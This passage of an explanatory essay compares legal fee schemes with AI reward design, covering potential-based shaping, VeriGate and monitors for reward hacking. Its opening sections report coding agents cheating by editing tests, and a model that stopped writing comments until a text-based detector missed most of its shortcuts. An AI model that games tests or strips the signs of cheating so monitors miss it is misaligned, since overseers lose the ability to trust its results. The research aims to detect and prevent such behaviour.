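| Successful shortcuts only | 0.133–0.650 |
| All attempted shortcuts | 0.962–0.998 |

Most of the detectors trained on successes did worse than guessing. The labels in their training data may explain this. When the agent could edit the tests, only 294 of the 11,003 attempted shortcuts counted as successes. The other 97% received the same label as honest work, so a detector could learn to treat signs of a shortcut as signs of honest work. When the agent could not edit the tests, 79% of attempted shortcuts in the training data succeeded, and the difference between the two kinds of detector was much smaller.

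A law firm would make the same mistake if it trained reviewers to recognise padding only from inflated entries that clients had paid. Inflated entries that clients had refused to pay would then count as honest. The firm would do better to use every inflated entry as an example of padding, whether or not the client paid.

Jiang and colleagues then used a detector in training. The reward was:

reward = pass − λ × suspicion

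Here "pass" is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, suspicion runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A shortcut that passes with a suspicion of 0.9 earns 1 − 0.9λ, while an honest failure with no suspicion earns 0. In one series of runs, the results after 120 training steps were:

| λ | Reward for a shortcut with suspicion 0.9 | Share of passing programs that cheated | Honest passes, as a share of all attempts |
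|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 82% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 30% | 23% |
| 10 | −8 | 3% | 27% |

A weak penalty hardly helped, because a shortcut still earned more than an honest failure even when the detector was almost certain it had found a shortcut. Strong penalties reduced cheating and increased honest passes. But some honest passes were still incorrect programs. With strong penalties, programs that also passed the hidden tests made up only 16–17% of all attempts.

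This detector kept working while the model trained against it, but a simpler one, which judged the finished files by the words they contained, did not. After 240 steps, the model had largely stopped writing comments, the notes that explain a program to human readers. The simpler detector now missed 339 of 344 shortcuts, and 46% of passing programs in training again used a shortcut. Another detector, which examined features of the code and tests themselves, kept working over the same period, and only 1.2% of passing programs used a shortcut.

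Comments do not affect whether a program runs, so the model could drop them without any loss, as it could drop references to shortcuts in Google's run. It is harder to remove every sign of a shortcut from the code while still using the shortcut. The evidence comes from one small model and at most 360 training steps, and Jiang and colleagues did not test a model trying to defeat the detector.

These results suggest, by inference, that it matters which record the overseer grades in process-based supervision. A calculation in a mathematics solution or an edit to a program is part of the work, so an overseer can check it directly. An agent's stated reason for making the edit is closer to a lawyer's time entry. The overseer can use that reason to decide where to look, but rewarding or punishing the agent for it gives the agent an incentive to change the stated reason without changing the work.

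## Schemes that combine payment for work and for results

In the $6,000 case, forty more hours of work would cost $3,000 and add $6,000 to the recovery, but a lawyer on a one-third fee would receive only $2,000 of the increase and so would settle. An hourly fee would pay for the extra hours, but also for hours that added nothing. Several legal fee arrangements combine payment for work with payment for results, and AI researchers have combined scores for individual steps with checks of the final answer.

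### An hourly fee plus a percentage

Kevin Clermont and John Currivan proposed one such fee in *Improving on the Contingent Fee* (1978). The lawyer receives nothing unless the client recovers money. If she does, the lawyer receives:

value of hours worked + percentage × (recovery − value of hours worked)

Suppose the lawyer's time is worth $75 an hour and the percentage is 10%. Settling the $6,000 case after twenty hours earns the lawyer $1,500 + $450 = $1,950. Going to trial earns $4,500 + $750 = $5,250. The lawyer goes to trial because the extra forty hours earn $3,300, and they are worth only $3,000 elsewhere. If those hours added only $1,500 to the recovery, the lawyer would earn $2,850 for them and would settle instead. The fee therefore discourages both early settlement and padding.

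Polinsky and Rubinfeld (2001) point out in *Aligning the Interests of Lawyers and Clients* that this works fully only if the client is certain to recover something. Suppose the trial has a 75% chance of bringing in $16,000 and a 25% chance of bringing in nothing. The average is still $12,000, but a quarter of the time the lawyer earns nothing for sixty hours of work. With the percentage set at 10%, the lawyer now does better by settling. A percentage above about 27% would make the trial worthwhile for the lawyer, but the fee for settling would then rise to about $2,700 of the $6,000 settlement. Clermont and Currivan acknowledged the problem but argued that their fee was still a substantial improvement on hourly and contingent fees.

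Litigation funders, companies that pay for lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds, use a version in which the lawyer keeps the hourly part even if the case fails. Fitzpatrick and William Marra describe it in *How Litigation Finance Strengthens the Attorney-Client Relationship* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). The funder typically pays part of the lawyer's normal rate, such as half, and the lawyer also receives a moderate percentage of the recovery. Ethics rules forbid funders to control a case, so funders rely on the fee to discourage both overbilling and neglect.

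Suppose the percentage is 20%. The lawyer bears half the cost of each hour and receives a fifth of what it adds to the recovery, so a self-interested lawyer stops when another hour would still add two and a half times its cost. This is only slightly better than an ordinary one-third fee, under which the lawyer stops at three times the cost. The funder would have to pay 80% of the cost for the lawyer to keep working until another hour added no more than it cost. Fitzpatrick and Marra accept in *Agency costs in third-party litigation finance reconsidered* (2025) that funders align these interests imperfectly. Marra has a commercial interest in the subject, since he directs litigation finance at Certum Group.

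A lawyer who receives the full hourly rate plus a percentage of the recovery bears none of the cost. Barnett (2015), in *High Rates and Better Outcomes*, describes an agreement for full hourly fees plus 15% of any recovery, which a federal appeals court upheld. The case settled for $188 million, so the lawyers' percentage came to more than $28 million for work worth less than $5 million. Such a fee gives an hourly lawyer a reason to care about the result, but it leaves the incentive to pad hours.

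### Staged percentages and the lodestar cross-check

Some contingent fee percentages rise as a case progresses. If the lawyer in the $6,000 case received a third for settling but 45% after a trial, the lawyer would earn $5,400 from a trial instead of $4,000. The forty extra hours would then bring in $3,400, enough to make them worthwhile.

The jump in the percentage can also make a lawyer refuse a good offer. Suppose the defendant offers $11,500 on the eve of trial, when only $1,000 of work remains and the trial would bring in $12,000. Client and lawyer together would be better off accepting. But the lawyer would earn $3,833 by settling and $4,400 by going to trial, after deducting the cost of the work, while the trial would leave the client $1,067 worse off. A lawyer with 45% also stops working too early, when another hour would still add more than twice its cost to the recovery. Polinsky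 and Rubinfeld accept that different percentages for settlement and trial would generally improve on the ordinary contingent fee, but not enough to match what an informed client would choose.

In class actions, many judges calculate the fee as a percentage of the recovery, then check it against the lawyers' hours. In this lodestar cross-check, they divide the fee by the lodestar, which is the hours worked multiplied by a reasonable hourly rate, to prevent a fee far out of proportion to the work. According to DiCello Levitt's *Arguing Class Actions*, courts commonly accept a fee between one and four times the lodestar.

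The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *In re Zoom Securities Litigation* (2025), considered a request of this kind. The lawyers wanted 18.75% of a $150 million settlement, or $28.1 million, for work with a lodestar of $2.6 million. The judge contrasted this request, which was more than ten times the lodestar, with an earlier award of $75 million that was only 2.5 times its lodestar.

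The check limits overpayment but can weaken the incentive the percentage was meant to provide, as the plaintiffs' firm DiCello Levitt complains. With a limit of four times the lodestar, the fee in the Zoom case would have stopped growing once the settlement reached about $56 million.

Lawyers also cannot be sure in advance whether the limit will apply. Gupta Wessler (2021), a law firm defending a fee award, told the Supreme Court that every federal appeals court treats the cross-check as optional. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit (2023) described a case in which lawyers for health insurers told potential class members that they would seek at most 5% of the recovery, but that the exact fee would depend partly on a cross-check.

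### Sharing the cost as well as the recovery

Polinsky and Rubinfeld traced the conflict to a mismatch. A contingent fee lawyer typically receives 25% to 40% of the recovery but bears all of the cost. Their proposal, which they published in final form in 2003, makes the two shares equal. If R is the recovery, C the cost of the work and s the lawyer's share of both, the lawyer's gain is:

sR − sC = s(R − C)

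Multiplying the gain by s changes its size but not which choice makes it largest. The lawyer therefore stops where the alter ego lawyer would, when one more hour would add only as much as it costs. In the $6,000 case, a lawyer with a one-third share would receive $2,000 for the extra forty hours and bear only $1,000 of their cost, and so would go to trial. The same rule applies to settling a case and to deciding whether to take it.

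Their own example is a lawsuit worth $60,000 if it succeeds. The chance of winning is 40% with thirty hours of work and 70% with sixty, and each hour costs $200. These are the average gains after costs:

| | 30 hours | 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Informed client paying by the hour | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| Lawyer with 25% of the award and all of the cost | $0 | −$1,500 |
| Lawyer with 25% of the award and 25% of the cost | $4,500 | $7,500 |

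Someone has to pay the other 75% of the cost, whether the case succeeds or fails. Polinsky and Rubinfeld have a "third-party administrator" pay it, a business that hires the lawyer for the client. Lawyers bid for the case by offering the administrator an upfront fee. Competition pushes the bids up to what the case is worth to the lawyer, here $7,500, so the winner earns only the normal hourly rate.

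At a 25% share, the administrator would pay $9,000 towards the lawyer's costs and receive $7,500. To break even, it needs to give the lawyer a slightly larger share, which raises the bids and reduces the costs it must cover. In this example the break-even share is two sevenths, or about 28.6%. The administrator then pays and receives about $8,571, and the client gets five sevenths of an average award of $42,000. That is $30,000, the same as an informed client would keep.

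The client could pay the rest of the lawyer's cost herself and collect the starting fee, but she could lose money if the case failed. Selling the whole case to the lawyer would also align their interests, but legal rules forbid it, and the client would have no reason to give evidence after the sale.

Unlike an ordinary contingent fee, the scheme depends on an honest record of hours. Polinsky and Rubinfeld expect audits, legal penalties and the threat of losing future cases to control overbilling. They add that a lawyer gains less from billing a false hour under this scheme than under an hourly fee, because the administrator reimburses only part of it. If the lawyer's share is 25%, however, a false hour billed at $200 still brings in $150.

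The administrator must also know what an hour of the lawyer's time costs. Suppose it reimburses two thirds of a $250 rate when the lawyer's true cost is $200. The lawyer then bears only about $33 of each hour's cost and, with a one-third share of the recovery, keeps working until another hour adds only $100 to the recovery, so setting the rate too high brings back padding.

Polinsky and Rubinfeld prove their result mathematically, assuming that nobody minds risk, and report no trial of the scheme. Funders' contracts are the closest thing to it in practice. Fitzpatrick and Marra modelled common arrangements, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Does Third-Party Litigation Finance Increase Agency Costs?*, but they did not measure whether lawyers paid this way worked more usefully or recovered more money. None of the studies described here compares Clermont and Currivan's fee or staged percentages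 with an ordinary fee in similar cases.

### Step rewards that cancel out

AI developers can add rewards for steps without changing which behaviour earns the most overall. The method, called potential-based shaping, dates from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Each step earns the change in an estimate of progress, known as the potential:

step reward = any outcome reward + estimate after the step − estimate before it

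The estimate counts as zero once the task is over. Suppose a model starts a problem with an estimated 20% chance of success and eventually gives the right answer, which earns 1 point:

| Step | Estimate before | Estimate after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a useful equation | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Repeats the equation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Solves it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Gives the right answer | 0.9 | 0 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |

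The total is 0.8, the final reward of 1 minus the starting estimate of 0.2. Each estimate in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. Every attempt at the problem has the same starting estimate, so only the outcome affects which attempt scores highest. The repeated equation adds nothing to the total, whereas it would have raised a sum of step scores.

The estimates need not be accurate. If the repeated equation caused the estimator to wrongly raise its figure from 0.5 to 0.8, that step would earn 0.3, but later steps would earn 0.3 less in total. A wrong answer at the end would still bring the total to −0.2, whatever the estimates had been along the way.

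The cancellation works only if training credits early steps with later rewards. MONA removes those later rewards, so the eventual deduction would never count against the step that had inflated the estimate. Shaping with an outcome reward also keeps the incentive for multi-step reward hacking that MONA removes.

### When step rewards preserve the best behaviour

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give a general condition for step rewards to be safe in this sense. At every point in a task, it requires:

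best actions under the step rewards ⊆ best actions for the final result

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. "Best under the step rewards" refers to the total an agent can earn from the current step and all later ones. If the condition holds, any agent that maximizes its step rewards also gets the best final result it can. If it fails anywhere, some agent could maximize its step rewards and get a worse result. Even a tie in total step rewards between a good action and a bad one makes the condition fail.

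The two sets of rewards do not have to be equal. Suppose the best action has a 0.8 probability of success and the next best has 0.6. If the step rewards are off by less than 0.1 for each action, the best one will still rank first.

Rewards for immediate progress can easily violate the condition. For example, an agent might have time for either a quick search that raises its chance of a right answer from 50% to 60%, or a two-part test that leaves the chance at 50% after the first part but raises it to 90% after the second. It should choose the test, but an agent trained only on immediate progress will choose the search.

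Wu and colleagues tested this with a task in which a model had to identify a hidden target by calling tools. Each call carried a penalty and returned imperfect evidence, and the best strategy could be calculated exactly. Models rewarded for the final result behaved most like that strategy, while those rewarded for immediate progress behaved most like a rule that looks one step ahead. A shaped process reward kept the model close to the best strategy.

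They then varied the weight given to later progress when crediting the current action, from 0 (none) to 1 (full weight). Between weights of 0.5 and 0.7, the models switched from resembling the short-sighted rule to resembling the best strategy. Violations of the condition disappeared from the test situations between 0.90 and 0.95, and the models' behaviour changed little above that.

The contrast between rewards for results and rewards for immediate progress also appeared in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, though that test did not include the shaped reward. Wu and colleagues caution that their tasks were small and that they built the shaped reward to preserve the best actions exactly. Their results therefore do not show what happens with a trained step-scorer whose errors are unknown.

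### Letting the final answer decide when steps count

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only when checked answers give the model nothing to learn from. In group-relative training, this happens whenever every attempt at a problem fails. For one small model, every attempt failed on 45.6% of the problems in a mathematics training set, and after a full pass through the data, every attempt still failed on 39.9%.

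With eight attempts at each problem, VeriGate works as follows:

- If some answers are right and others wrong, training uses only the checked answers.
- If all eight are wrong, training uses scores from a process reward model.
- If all eight are right, the step scores remain unused.

When the step scores apply, each step gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the attempt. The program then subtracts the average credit across all attempts at that problem and divides the result by the credits' typical spread. A writing style that raised every step's credit by the same amount would therefore not change the final values.

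Agrawal and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 model on six sets of mathematics problems. These are the average shares of correct answers, giving each set equal weight:

| Training reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Checked answers only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% | Not tested |
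| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

*VeriGate* reports average relative gains of about 20% and 12%, but in percentage points the gains over using checked answers alone are about 3.0 and 1.6. Part of the larger model's reported gain comes from one set of thirty problems, of which it solved three instead of two. For the smaller model, the corrected algorithm from Liu and colleagues' work on R1-Zero scored 26.6% without any step scores, which means that a simpler method could achieve much of the gain.

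The evidence for the gate itself is stronger, because the small model scored about six points lower without it. Simply adding the checked answer to every step score did not consistently improve accuracy at any of the several weights tried, and sometimes reduced it.

The researchers also checked for reward hacking by scoring the solutions with a second process reward model that was not used in training. A model trained only on multiplied step scores averaged 0.51 on the process reward model used in its training but 0.03 on the second one. VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both models got fewer than 2% of the answers right in this comparison, so although VeriGate's reasoning may have been better, it did not lead to more correct answers.

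VeriGate may still encourage padding on problems where every attempt fails, because the early steps of a longer attempt receive credit from more later steps. Subtracting the group's average doesn't remove this advantage. The gate limits the risk, because the step scores stop counting for a problem once any attempt gets the right answer. The risk is inferred from the formula, and Agrawal and colleagues found that a version that didn't credit steps with later scores did worse, though they tested only mathematics.

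### What no mixture can repair

None of these sources compares the legal and AI remedies, but cost sharing and potential-based shaping are mathematically similar. Cost sharing multiplies the joint gain by a fixed share, shaping subtracts a fixed starting estimate from the outcome, and neither operation changes which choice is best. Shaping is easier to implement because the developer's program calculates every reward, whereas cost sharing relies on a lawyer's report of hours and an estimate of what they cost.

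A judge who applies the lodestar cross-check uses the lawyers' own record of their work to limit what they earn from a result. VeriGate does the reverse, letting a checked result override the scores for work. VeriGate's approach makes more sense where a program can reliably check the result, as in mathematics, than in a class action whose settlement is hard to value.

A dissenting judge raised that difficulty in an opinion, published by FindLaw, in a case about Bank of America's $35 charges for overdrawn accounts. The majority held that the trial judge did not have to perform a cross-check. The dissenter thought the trial judge should have done one, and had also overvalued the settlement when calculating the percentage.

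An overvalued result distorts every fee that depends on it. Suppose lawyers can obtain either $60 million in cash or a package of promises that a court will value at $100 million but is worth only $40 million to class members. If both take the same amount of work, lawyers paid a percentage of the result will prefer the promises, even if they also bear the right share of the cost. A cross-check might reduce their fee but would not give them a reason to choose the cash.

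The same problem arises when a program passes its tests by a shortcut. Potential-based shaping preserves whatever behaviour earns the highest outcome reward, even if that behaviour is the shortcut. If one attempt passes by cheating and seven honest attempts fail, VeriGate counts the cheat as the only correct answer and does not use the step scores that might have exposed it.

A developer who distrusts the measure of success may therefore want step rewards that violate Wu and colleagues' condition. MONA's step rewards violate it by design, which is why its agent received less reward in the loan experiment than the agent that cheated.
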